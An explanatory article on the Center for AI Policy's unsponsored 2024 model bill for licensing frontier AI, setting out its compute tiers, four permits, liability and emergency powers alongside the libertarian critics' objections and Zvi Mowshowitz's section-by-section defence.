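# The Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024 and its critics

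## The Center for AI Policy and its 2024 model bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is a draft law that the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published on 9 April 2024. It would have created a federal agency to grant or refuse permits for the most capable AI systems, given the government emergency powers to halt AI work, and exposed developers to heavy liability for harm. No member of Congress introduced it.

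Libertarian writers and other sceptics of AI regulation still cite the 2024 bill as proof of what AI safety advocates want when they write the rules themselves. Its defenders reply that it was one group's serious first draft and that the critics misdescribed it.

### What the Center feared

The Center worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and by 2025 it focused mainly on three. The first was that an AI system might help someone build a biological weapon they could not have built alone. The second was an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that are good at AI research build better successors, which build better ones again, faster than people can follow or correct. The third was gradual disempowerment, in which people hand more and more work and decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back.

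Most AI software comes nowhere near any of this, as the Center said. It aimed its proposals at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as the large models behind ChatGPT. Because which systems are most capable keeps changing, frontier AI is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually rely on something they can count, the computation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

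The lowest threshold in the Center's 2024 bill was 10^24 FLOP. Crossing it would have required developers to register and test, but not yet to get a permit. The threshold in SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that critics often discussed together with the Center's, was a hundred times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Scott Alexander, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), described models above that threshold as a bit bigger than any then in existence, including GPT-4.

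A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and whoever has them has the model. Some developers, including Meta, publish theirs, a practice known as releasing open weights and often loosely called open source. Anyone can then run, study or retrain the model, and nobody can recall it. A rule that relies on the developer to monitor users or switch the system off has very little effect once the weights are public. Programmers who build on open models therefore had a great deal to lose from a permit system, which explains much of the early anger at the bill.

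### The group behind the bill

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. Its first executive director was Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher. Jason Green-Lowe joined as legislative director, which made him the main drafter of the group's legislation, and he was also running the organisation by the time the bill came out. According to the Center's *Jason Green-Lowe* page, he has a Harvard law degree and more than a decade of experience as a product safety litigator and a compliance counsellor for nonprofits.

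The founders' launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, described the main parts of the 2024 bill months before its text was public. The founders wanted to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government, with a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and have the power to shut down frontier development in a clear emergency.

The Center for AI Policy's first definition of frontier AI, in 2023, covered any model trained on more than a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and any model that scored above 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Developers pointed out that the token criterion alone would cover nearly every open language model released in the previous six months, and that hobbyists and academics used those models every day. The Center dropped that criterion and announced that it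 would move to a system of tiers, in which models of lower concern would only need to report. The tiers in the 2024 bill came at least partly from this dispute.

The Center organised itself as a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" organisations. This suited a group whose whole purpose was to persuade Congress to pass a law, because a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and endorse candidates, while an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), may do only a limited amount of lobbying. But donors to a 501(c)(4) do not get the tax deduction that a charity can offer, and many foundations cannot easily give to one, so the Center depended on a fairly small pool of donors.

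The Center made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. For most of its first year it had five or fewer full-time employees, and it probably had about that many when it released the bill. It did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025, when it needed roughly $1.6 million a year to keep operating. Despite the Center's small size, its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices by May 2025.

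### Why publish a bill that nobody has sponsored?

Only members of Congress can introduce bills in Congress, but an outside group can draft one, known as a model bill, and hope that a member will introduce it. A model bill has no legal standing, and lawmakers can copy, adapt or ignore it. The practice is best known from US state legislatures, where the American Legislative Exchange Council has supplied conservative legislators with model bills for decades.

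In *Model Legislation* (2024), the web page that carried the bill, the Center for AI Policy's staff said they hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of it, and offered to help adapt portions to different people's needs. An office that cared only about whistleblowers, for example, could use the whistleblower section alone.

Green-Lowe also wanted a finished text ready before the next chance to legislate, which might come only after a disaster. He later argued that advocates had already wasted one chance in the spring of 2023, when warnings from figures such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alarmed Congress but the AI safety movement had no concrete law to offer. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, a statement of 16 May 2024 on the report of a bipartisan Senate working group, the Center complained that Congress had known for a year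 that it needed more information about AI risks. The Center said its model bill would create an office with the staff and authority to collect that information.

The Center does not seem to have expected its bill to pass quickly. It later conceded on its *CAIP work* page that building support for the model legislation "will take time", and suggested smaller measures for offices that wanted to act that year.

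No sponsor has traded away a clause of the model bill to win a vote, and no industry lobbyist has softened a definition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and broadly favours regulating it, saw the effect of this in the bill's liability rules. In *RTFB* (2024), he judged that those rules probably went too far and that compromise would be wise, then added that this "is the way of model bills".

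### Spring 2024

The text first appeared in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a page dated 11 March that offered the draft to Congress and tied it to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. Four weeks later the Center formally launched the bill with a press release, a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe called the bill "a safety net for the digital age". He argued that private AI companies lacked the right incentives to fully address the risk, as leading developers had acknowledged, and that the government had to be ready to step in fast in an emergency.

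Politico Pro, a subscription news service for policy professionals, covered the launch the same day and noted that the draft had no congressional sponsors yet. Green-Lowe told its reporter that the Center had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the bill and four briefings for congressional staff. This was a fair amount of work for a tiny group that had registered its first lobbyist only the previous December.

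Arguments about the bill began on social media at once, and Mowshowitz recorded many of them in his post of 10 April. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of new technology, said it was the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation he had read in his career. He thought it should slam shut the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians are willing to discuss. Matt Mittelsteadt criticised the clause on what courts should do if they found part of the law unconstitutional. Jeremiah Johnson thought the proposal so incompetent that it would set back the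 cause of regulation.

Mowshowitz reviewed the bill section by section and thought it serious and thoughtful, with real flaws. He also showed it, without giving his own opinion, to an acquaintance who did political work on other subjects. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted, called it "a very good v1", and objected mainly that it created a new agency where an existing one might have served.

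Mowshowitz also missed things in the bill that other readers caught. He at first skipped the sections on how the agency would make rules and relied on a summary from Gemini, Google's AI model. He went back to them because Chilson had quoted from them, and then agreed that one provision should be removed. He had also assumed the clause on the courts was boilerplate until Mittelsteadt pointed it out. When he asked his Twitter followers to read the bill too, one person did. Much of the public's early impression of the 2024 bill came from a handful of people and a few quoted paragraphs.

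### From one bill to a movement

By early July Chilson had broadened his complaint into an article for Reason, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (2024), which treated the 2024 bill and SB 1047 as products of a radical faction within effective altruism. Effective altruism, or EA, is a philanthropic movement that began from the idea that donors should do the most good they can per dollar. Some of its members came to believe that preventing human extinction outweighs almost any other good, because so many future lives depend on it, and some of its money now supports work on AI safety. The 2024 bill did have a personal connection to the movement, since Green-Lowe has said that he had been an effective altruist for about fifteen years.

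Chilson argued that extremists publish manifestos but seldom write legislation that shows how far they would go. In his view, this bill was such legislation, and the powers in it were dictatorial. Green-Lowe answered on 8 July with a letter to the magazine's editor, which the Center for AI Policy listed under a line calling the critique "deeply misleading".

On 29 April 2025 the Center published a rewritten version of the bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which relied more on private auditors. Within weeks it had run out of money. Jakub Kraus, who had been with the Center since its first year, announced in its last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77* (2025), that it was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future", though he held out some hope of new donors. Transformer, an outside newsletter on AI policy, also reported the closure in *The moratorium fight continues* (2025).

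The Center for AI Policy seems not to have been rescued. In August 2026 its home page still carried a notice that it had ceased most of its active operations. The notice listed two exceptions, a confidential review service for draft legislation and a network of student groups. The center's *Policy Advocacy Network* page listed 25 member organisations and more than 150 students, whom the network trains to show politicians what advanced AI can do.

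The bill has no sponsor and, for most purposes, no author to defend it, but Chilson's argument based on it remains. He draws conclusions about a movement from a bill that one of its groups wrote. This inference has some merit, because a group that drafts alone makes few concessions, so its text should be closer to what the group really wants than a bill written by a committee of Congress would be.

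But drafters also ask for more than they expect to get, and sometimes they leave out what they think nobody will listen to. Green-Lowe described doing the latter in 2025. He said congressional staff responded with blank stares to talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research, so the Center pushed the strongest measures it thought they would listen to. A model bill can therefore overstate what its drafters want in some clauses and understate it in others. Even if the bill showed exactly what the Center wanted, it would reflect the views of perhaps five employees in the spring of 2024. The field also included researchers, donors and larger advocacy groups, who didn't have to agree with them.

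## What the bill would have done: tiers, permits, liability and emergency powers

The 2024 bill would have sorted AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they might be, with more duties for developers at higher tiers. Developers of small systems would have had no duties, while developers of the most capable systems would have needed separate permits for their hardware, training the model, possessing the finished weights and releasing the model to users. This section relies mainly on Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the bill in *RTFB*, with some further clauses from Chilson's article in Reason.

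### A new agency

The bill would have created a federal regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would have appointed its head, the Administrator, with Senate confirmation.

The bill included rules to keep the AI industry from staffing its own regulator. Nobody in a senior post could have owned AI stocks or worked at a frontier lab within the previous three years. After leaving, senior officials could not have lobbied for three years and could have accepted only "reasonable compensation". Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, so these rules would have shrunk the pool of candidates. Mowshowitz worried about revolving doors but also feared that the rules were too harsh. To help with recruiting, the agency could have hired faster than usual and paid 150 per cent of base pay in many jobs.

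The bill would have given a second official, the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, legal standing to challenge the Administrator for not being cautious enough. Jules Robins, the one reader who took up Mowshowitz's request on Twitter, liked this feature but thought that confidentiality rules might get in the deputy's way.

Permit applicants would pay fees, although the bill set no amounts. It made exceptions for research, for open-source projects and for applicants who qualified for a short form, and it provided for support for small businesses. Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would fund itself through fees and fines, which he thought would give it a reason to levy them.

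The agency would send Congress a report with statistics every year. It would also write most of the detailed rules, and the bill included clauses meant to protect those rules from delay or reversal by Congress and the courts.

### Which models counted

Tier 1, or low concern, was for systems without any capability likely to pose a major security risk. Their developers had no duties. Initially, a system belonged in this tier if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP.

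Tier 2, or medium concern, started at 10^24 FLOP. The drafters worried that a system in this tier might turn out somewhat more powerful or harder to control than its developer expected, and might then substantially speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous artificial agents.

Tier 3, or high concern, covered any system with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk. It also covered systems at or very near the frontier of AI development, on the grounds that nobody fully understands the threats they pose. A leading company's newest model could therefore be placed in Tier 3 before anyone had shown it could do anything dangerous.

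A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training compute, in FLOP, as roughly six times its number of weights times its number of training tokens. By this estimate, at least three models had crossed the 10^24 FLOP threshold for Tier 2 by April 2024. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, fell just short at about 8×10^23. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights and 780 billion training tokens, comes to about 2.5×10^24. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi research institute trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and released with open weights in 2023, comes to about 3.8×10^24. Nine days after the Center launched the bill, Meta released Llama 3, whose 70-billion-weight version was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, or about 6×10^24 FLOP.

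The best commercial systems were trained with more compute. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2×10^25 FLOP. The European Union had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its AI Act, which SecurityWeek reported covered some systems already in operation. In a later statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said the threshold covered "a handful of models" when the Act passed. The Center's lower threshold would have covered those models and a second rank of strong models, some of them free to download.

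A training run of 10^24 FLOP has since become ordinary. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, includes a model with 8 billion weights that runs on a good laptop. Alibaba trained the family on about 36 trillion tokens, so training that model took roughly 1.7×10^24 FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^24 FLOP below the frontier and 10^25 at it. It described a threshold below the frontier as the most cautious choice, but one that might burden developers needlessly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the start of Tier 2, by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 103 to 306.

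Mowshowitz thought the threshold too low even in 2024. The agency could change it by updating the bill's technical definitions. The agency also had to review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz thought it should also use this review to drop any threshold that no longer made sense.

Computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance tends to fall quickly as software and hardware improve, and that some small models have set new records. A rule based only on FLOP would miss a small model with a dangerous skill. The 2024 bill also relied on test scores, at least for models that had already reached Tier 2.

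### Registration and monthly tests

Anyone training a Tier 2 system would have had to register a plan beforehand. The plan had to state who would do the training, the most computation they would use, the system's purpose and where the training would happen, including any cloud service. It also had to give the system's final scores on benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, chosen by the agency. Mowshowitz found this odd, since nobody has final scores before training begins, though the drafters may have meant forecasts.

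The bill would have required developers to test a model every month during training. A model that reached 80 per cent on any of a set list of benchmarks would have counted as high-concern, and its developer would have had to stop training and report to the agency. A developer could therefore have begun a project without a permit and needed several before finishing it.

### The class left undefined

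The bill also created a class of "extremely high-concern" systems above Tier 3. It gave the agency 12 months from passage to define the class and 30 months to write the requirements for deployment.

The bill said the agency should consider whether the system's basic design was safe and whether there were mathematical proofs that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what its developers intended. The agency should also consider whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without human help, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

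Mowshowitz answered no to each of these questions, though he thought future research might change the answer for proofs and new designs. In his reading, nobody would get permission for a system in this class any time soon. Which systems the class covered would depend entirely on a definition that did not yet exist.

### Four permits

A high-concern system would have needed four permits, each for a specific model or set of machines. A substantial change would have required a new application. A grandfather clause covered existing systems.

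The hardware permit would have covered a specific collection of hardware, so a company that wanted to expand its data centre substantially would have had to apply again. The agency would have looked at how the applicant checked its customers' identities, controlled what they did with the machines, and protected the equipment from hackers and thieves.

The bill also set up a registry for all high-performance AI hardware. Under the wording Chilson quoted in Reason, anyone who wanted to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip had to file a form, and failing to file it was a crime. The registry would show the government who had enough chips to train a frontier model. Mowshowitz wanted to know exactly which chips counted as high-performance. Robins was concerned that developers might train a frontier model without gathering a large stock of specialised chips in one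 place, as a Google paper suggested. Mowshowitz shared the concern but expected such methods to stay inefficient for some time.

To get a training permit, a developer would have had to set out the system's maximum intended capabilities, explain why they were safe and offer a theory that predicted how they would develop. The developer would also have needed a plan in case the theory turned out wrong, which might mean stopping training altogether and telling the government. The agency would have considered the schedule, the limit on computation, the developer's plan for detecting unauthorised access and its precautions against the model escaping during training. The application would also have covered who in the company and in government would learn what as training went on.

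The developer needed a new permit to add features that were not in the original one. It is unclear what counted as a feature. Mowshowitz also consulted Gemini on this clause. Its answer was that a customised version of ChatGPT would count even if nobody had changed the underlying model, that a new button for clearing the chat history might count, and that an improvement in speed or efficiency probably would not. Mowshowitz noted that efficiency matters more for safety than a button does, and that the clause needed refinement.

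A developer would also have needed a separate permit to possess each set of weights for a high-concern model. The agency would have considered whether the developer knew its customers' real identities, how it prevented theft, whether it limited access to people with the proper permits, and how dangerous the weights were. Mowshowitz took the last factor to imply that the bill recognised degrees of danger within Tier 3, although it didn't spell them out.

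The deployment permit allowed the developer to release a final version of the model to a specific set of users. Here the agency's considerations were the broadest:

- evidence that the model stayed robustly aligned under plausible conditions;
- a plan for tracing the system's use;
- a plan for preventing people in places without adequate AI safety laws from using or reverse engineering it;
- a plan to keep later changes, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or plug-ins, from making it more dangerous;
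- a plan to monitor it and, if needed, shut it down;
- the danger that it could advance AI capabilities itself, survive on its own or spread copies of itself;
- direct catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or hacking.

If the model or its user base changed substantially, the developer would have had to apply again. Mowshowitz thought this could make sense if a company could choose between a permit covering all users and a narrower one, perhaps for research, with looser standards.

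### How the agency would decide

The agency would score each application against the considerations for that permit. It would have to write rules for scoring and approval, and update its criteria at least once a year. The bill set no passing score and mostly did not say how much weight each consideration should get. It listed precautions the agency could require, including outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a system), limits on computation and watermarks. If the agency left out anything on the list, it would have to explain why. The agency could also require the developer to carry insurance.

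The agency would assess the applicant as well as the model. It would consider the applicant's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, its record of forecasting what its systems could do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz concluded that following the rules did not entitle a company to a permit. The agency could turn down a developer it did not trust, and he thought officials might use this discretion to shut out newcomers or people they disliked, such as Elon Musk. But he thought a purely technical checklist would be easy to game, and that rules strict enough to stop a determined cheat would have to be harder on everyone else.

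The bill offered a fast track for less worrying systems, with an application form of less than two pages. Its examples included search engines, image generators, self-driving car software, and systems that plan routes, recommend products, detect fraud, find mineral deposits, or forecast the weather or the economy. Chilson and the Center later disagreed about whether the bill covered weather models at all.

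The examples on this list all have a narrow purpose. A company that fine-tuned a large general model to recommend films, for instance, would presumably qualify for the short form. Mowshowitz saw the sense in sparing such uses, but thought the decision should depend mainly on the system's capabilities. Robins pointed to a related gap in the tiers. A developer might train a very powerful model for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, that might require the model to learn a great deal about the world.

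The bill's section on open weights required the agency to weigh their risks and benefits fairly and make no automatic determinations. The risks included the difficulty of removing an open system from the market if it later proved dangerous, and the benefits included those of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. Open projects would still go through the same considerations as other projects. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for deployment in the original text, two of which are combined in the list above. He judged that a high-concern model with open weights would fail five, because its developer cannot trace it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent changes to it or shut it down, and users can train away its alignment. The text did not ban such models, but Mowshowitz did not see how one could pass.

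### Panels and appeals

The Administrator would appoint human officials called AI Judges. A panel of three, picked at random, would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. It would have 60 days, although the bill allowed for the possibility that the agency might lack the capacity to meet that deadline. The panel could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions.

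An applicant who lost could appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which could review the whole matter afresh where it saw fit, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz compared this with criminal procedure, which gives the defendant several chances because the worst mistake is to punish an innocent person. Here, the mistake he feared most was approving a dangerous model, yet the bill gave the extra chances to the companies.

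### One model from plan to release

Suppose the bill had become law and an imaginary company, Larkspur, wanted to train a general-purpose assistant using 3×10^25 FLOP. It had 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard choice for this work in 2024. If each chip managed about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the training would take about 108 days. Larkspur would have filed the registry form when it bought the chips.

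Larkspur's planned computation is thirty times the threshold for Tier 2. In the spring of 2024, that would have made the model one of the largest in the world. Larkspur would probably have needed its permits from the start, because the model would have been at or near the frontier. But suppose Larkspur begins later, when bigger competitors have moved the frontier, and nobody expects the model to have a dangerous capability. The model then starts in Tier 2, so Larkspur registers its plan with the agency and begins training without a permit.

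The run passes 10^24 FLOP on the fourth day. The monthly tests on day 30 and day 60 find nothing. On day 90, with about five sixths of the training done, the model scores 82 per cent on one of the listed benchmarks. Larkspur has to stop and report, and the model is now high-concern.

To continue, Larkspur needs permits for its hardware, the rest of the training and the weights it already has. It had prepared for this and files all three applications the same day. The training application is the hardest to write, because Larkspur has to explain how the model's abilities will develop, and the model has just done better than Larkspur's engineers expected. The panels take the full 60 days and approve the applications on condition that Larkspur hires an outside auditor and buys liability insurance.

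Larkspur resumes training on day 150 and finishes on day 168. It can then apply for a deployment permit, which is for the final version of the model. It proposes to sell businesses access through its own servers, where it can monitor use and switch the model off. A panel approves this after another 60 days, and the model goes on sale on day 228, about seven and a half months after training began. Without the permits, the model could have gone on sale on day 108. A slower panel, a request for revisions or an appeal would make the wait longer.

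Next time, Larkspur would probably apply for the first three permits before training, so that it would not have to leave its chips idle in the middle of the run. It would still have to go back to the agency if it added features, bought many more chips or opened the service to the general public.

The outcome would be harder to predict if Larkspur wanted to publish the weights. It could tell the panel about the benefits of open development, and the panel would have to consider them. But it could not offer to monitor the model or switch it off, and those offers had helped its first application.

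### Civil liability

A permit would not have protected a developer from being sued. The bill would have given AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant breached such a duty. The bill would also have added strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages even if it was careful.

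The bill made an exception for bona fide error. In some other American statutes, such as the one on debt collectors, this means an unintentional mistake made despite procedures to prevent it. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment, meaning its pursuit of aims the developer did not intend.

The bill would have made liability joint and several, so an injured person could collect all the damages from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes Larkspur's model, the resulting system disables a hospital's computers, and a court finds both companies liable for $50 million. If the small firm has only $1 million, the hospital can collect the other $49 million from Larkspur, or the full $50 million. Larkspur can usually try to recover the small firm's share afterwards, but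 it bears the risk that the firm can't pay. A developer that let others build on its model would therefore have had a strong reason to care who they were and whether they had insurance.

The bill would have let both private parties and the government sue. It would also have let courts award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the harm. Mowshowitz suggested that the bill had every liability provision one might expect.

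### Crimes and enforcement

The most serious offences were felonies, with prison terms of 10 to 25 years. Lesser ones were misdemeanours, with terms of six months to a year, plus fines.

| Subject | Felony | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit |
| Requirements | Knowingly violating the conditions of a permit | Failing to meet requirements through recklessness |
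| Applications | Knowingly making false statements | Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application |
| Safety measures and tests | Fraudulently claiming an intention to take precautions | Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to get less scrutiny |
| Emergencies | Ignoring an emergency order despite being able to comply | |

For most of these offences, prosecutors would have had to prove what the person knew or intended, so an honest mistake on a form would not have sent anyone to prison for ten years. Some of the penalties in the table are odd. For example, a developer who never asked for a permit faced at most a year in prison, while one who asked, was refused and trained the model anyway faced at least ten. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this created. He also thought cheating on a benchmark should be a felony, because it amounts to lying to the agency about how dangerous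 a model is.

The misdemeanour for "using" a frontier model without a permit could apply to people who had no part in building it. According to Chilson in Reason, the agency's own employees could also face prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the act.

Chilson also described the Administrator's investigative powers, which included subpoenas, compelled testimony, raids and demands for any evidence that seemed relevant. The Administrator could use these powers in what the bill called "proactive" investigations. The bill also protected whistleblowers who reported violations.

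### Emergency powers

The Administrator could act alone for a limited time. Chilson writes in *Reason* that this power was enough to shut down the entire frontier AI industry, and he gives the time limit as six months. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, says the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

A longer emergency would have required a declaration by the president, who could issue one for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI. Only Congress could extend it beyond that.

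An emergency declaration would have allowed the government to suspend permits, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. The government could also have required new safety precautions, limited access to hardware, stopped particular frontier AI activities, imposed a general moratorium or seized model weights. If Larkspur had been halfway through training when the president declared an emergency, the government could have ordered it to stop and taken the unfinished model, regardless of its permits.

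According to Chilson, once the president had declared an emergency, the Administrator could enforce such orders by seizing and destroying hardware and software. Guards could remove unauthorised people from a facility or take full control of a site and its equipment. The Administrator could also call on the FBI and the federal marshals, and direct officers from other federal law enforcement agencies.

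The list of emergency measures was open-ended. Its last item allowed any other action that fitted the law's general scheme and that the Administrator considered necessary to protect against "an imminent major security risk". The Administrator would make that judgement even if the president had started the emergency.

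## The critics' case that the bill shows what AI safety advocates want

On the day of the launch, Chilson linked to section 6 of the 2024 bill, on how the agency would make its rules, and criticized it as an attempt in "a mere six paragraphs" to get around any check from Congress or the courts. He later called the bill's emergency powers dictatorial. Reason's page about him, *Neil Chilson*, lists him as a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

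Chilson and the other early critics made claims about the bill's text, especially the powers the agency would have and who could stop it from using them, and about what the drafters and people like them really want. The reactions of April 2024 were mostly about the text. Chilson made the full argument about motive in July.

### An agency that would be hard to stop

Congress can overturn a federal agency's rules or cut its budget, courts can strike down rules that break the law, and a new president can appoint someone else to run the agency. Chilson thought the bill would weaken all of these controls.

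Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally waits 60 days before it takes effect, so that Congress has time to vote it down. The president can waive this delay in an emergency. Section 6 of the bill, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *RTFB*, would have let the Administrator waive it too, if that was necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk. Congress could still have voted the rule down afterwards.

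Once Congress has rejected a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. The bill would have treated a rule as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. If the agency had banned some kind of training above 10^25 FLOP and Congress had rejected the ban, the agency could have reissued it with a stricter threshold of 8×10^24 FLOP and put it into force at once. Congress could have voted again, but its resolution would have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and the president would often have appointed the Administrator. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, called this clause "shenanigans" and wanted to remove it.

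The bill would also have limited the courts. If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a judge could have weakened the rule or set it aside only if the challenger showed that doing so would pose no major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded their authority. The challenger would have needed clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require. Rules that relaxed the requirements would not have had this protection.

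In Reason, Chilson also pointed to what he called a one-way ratchet, a clause that let the Administrator update rules but made it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them. Even an Administrator appointed by a president who wanted lighter regulation would have found the rules easier to tighten than to relax.

Another paragraph dealt with the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court strikes down some agency rules because it thinks Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. Section 6 gave that authorisation in advance by expressly allowing the agency to make policy judgements about which safety measures were necessary and by requiring a broad reading of the whole act.

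Chilson also worried about the agency's funding. Congress controls most agencies partly through their annual budgets, but an agency funded by its own fees and fines needs no annual budget from Congress. He saw this as evidence of the backers' "disdain for democratic checks and balances", a claim about their motives.

In April he also described the whole bill as a "government jobs program for doomers". The bill's conflict-of-interest rules could have strengthened this worry about who would work at the agency, because they would have required it to look for senior experts outside the frontier labs, including in universities and advocacy groups.

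Mittelsteadt, who was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, found his evidence near the end of the bill. Many statutes have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The bill's version began with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". If striking down an unconstitutional part would leave the act ineffective, the clause asked courts to amend that part instead, so as to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permitted. Mittelsteadt paraphrased this as AI being "too scary to follow the constitution". That exaggerates, since the clause kept the Constitution as the limit, but it did ask judges to rewrite a law that they would normally just strike down.

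Duffield made the more basic objection that the bill was a system of prior restraint. This is an objection to requiring permits at all, regardless of who grants them, how carefully they do it, or how good the appeals process is. If writing and publishing software is a form of expression, a developer who needs permission to train a model is like a newspaper that needs permission to print.

Libertarians had raised a related concern before the Center published anything. In 2023, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government would need "Orwellian" levels of surveillance to stop people from training frontier systems without permission, according to the institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Thierer was talking about licensing in general, but the registry in the 2024 bill, which would have covered even the gift of a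 single chip, is close to what he had in mind.

These complaints are most persuasive when combined with the emergency powers. People tolerate emergency powers partly because somebody can take them back. Under the 2024 bill, one official could have halted the frontier AI industry for a time, and Congress and the courts would have had less control than usual over that official's ordinary rules. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely may accept this, because an agency that has to wait for Congress might act too late, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see the agency as the greater danger. Much of the disagreement about the bill is about how likely a catastrophe is, which a closer reading of its clauses would not settle.

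### What a draft law reveals

The early critics disagreed about how anyone came to write such a bill. Duffield seems to have blamed inexperience, since he began his comment by remarking that "these AI folks are pretty new to policy". Johnson blamed incompetence, while Chilson thought the drafters knew what they were doing.

A clumsy draft is poor evidence of what its drafters want, because a beginner might write the 20 per cent rule without seeing how an agency could use it. Mowshowitz's defence of the bill helps Chilson here. Mowshowitz concluded that the drafters had chosen their provisions very carefully, and that the critics objected because the bill was well written and would do its job. If he is right, it is fair to assume that the drafters meant what they wrote.

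In his Reason article, Chilson begins by crediting effective altruism with bringing pragmatism to philanthropy, where good intentions often count for more than results. He says the movement went wrong when it turned to longtermism, which he describes as giving each potential future life about the same weight as the life of someone alive today, so that human extinction becomes an infinite loss.

This reasoning works even if the loss from extinction is finite. Suppose the future could hold 10^15 people. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a billion lives on average. Compared with that, the costs of a permit system or of shutting down an industry for six months look trivial. Chilson says this reasoning motivates the people behind the bill.

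Chilson grants that other movements have extremists too, citing environmentalists, religions and the Luddites, but argues that those in effective altruism are prominent and well funded. His main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which had recently announced that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Chilson also cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, who had funded effective altruist causes.

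The argument depends mostly on its next step, from manifestos to legislation. Chilson doesn't explain at length why a bill should reveal more than an essay, but there is a good reason. An essayist can demand that AI be safe without saying how, while someone drafting a bill has to decide who needs permission, who can refuse it, and how many years in prison a person gets for ignoring a refusal.

One way to test this claim is to compare the bill with Yudkowsky's essay. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, quote the essay's main demands, which are that governments shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use, lower that cap over time, and track every graphics processor sold. The 2024 bill included the tracking, through its chip registry, and allowed a general moratorium in an emergency. But it had no permanent ban on large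 training runs and no falling cap, and a company that satisfied the agency could have trained a very large model. The overlap gives Chilson some support, but the Center's drafters asked for much less than Yudkowsky did.

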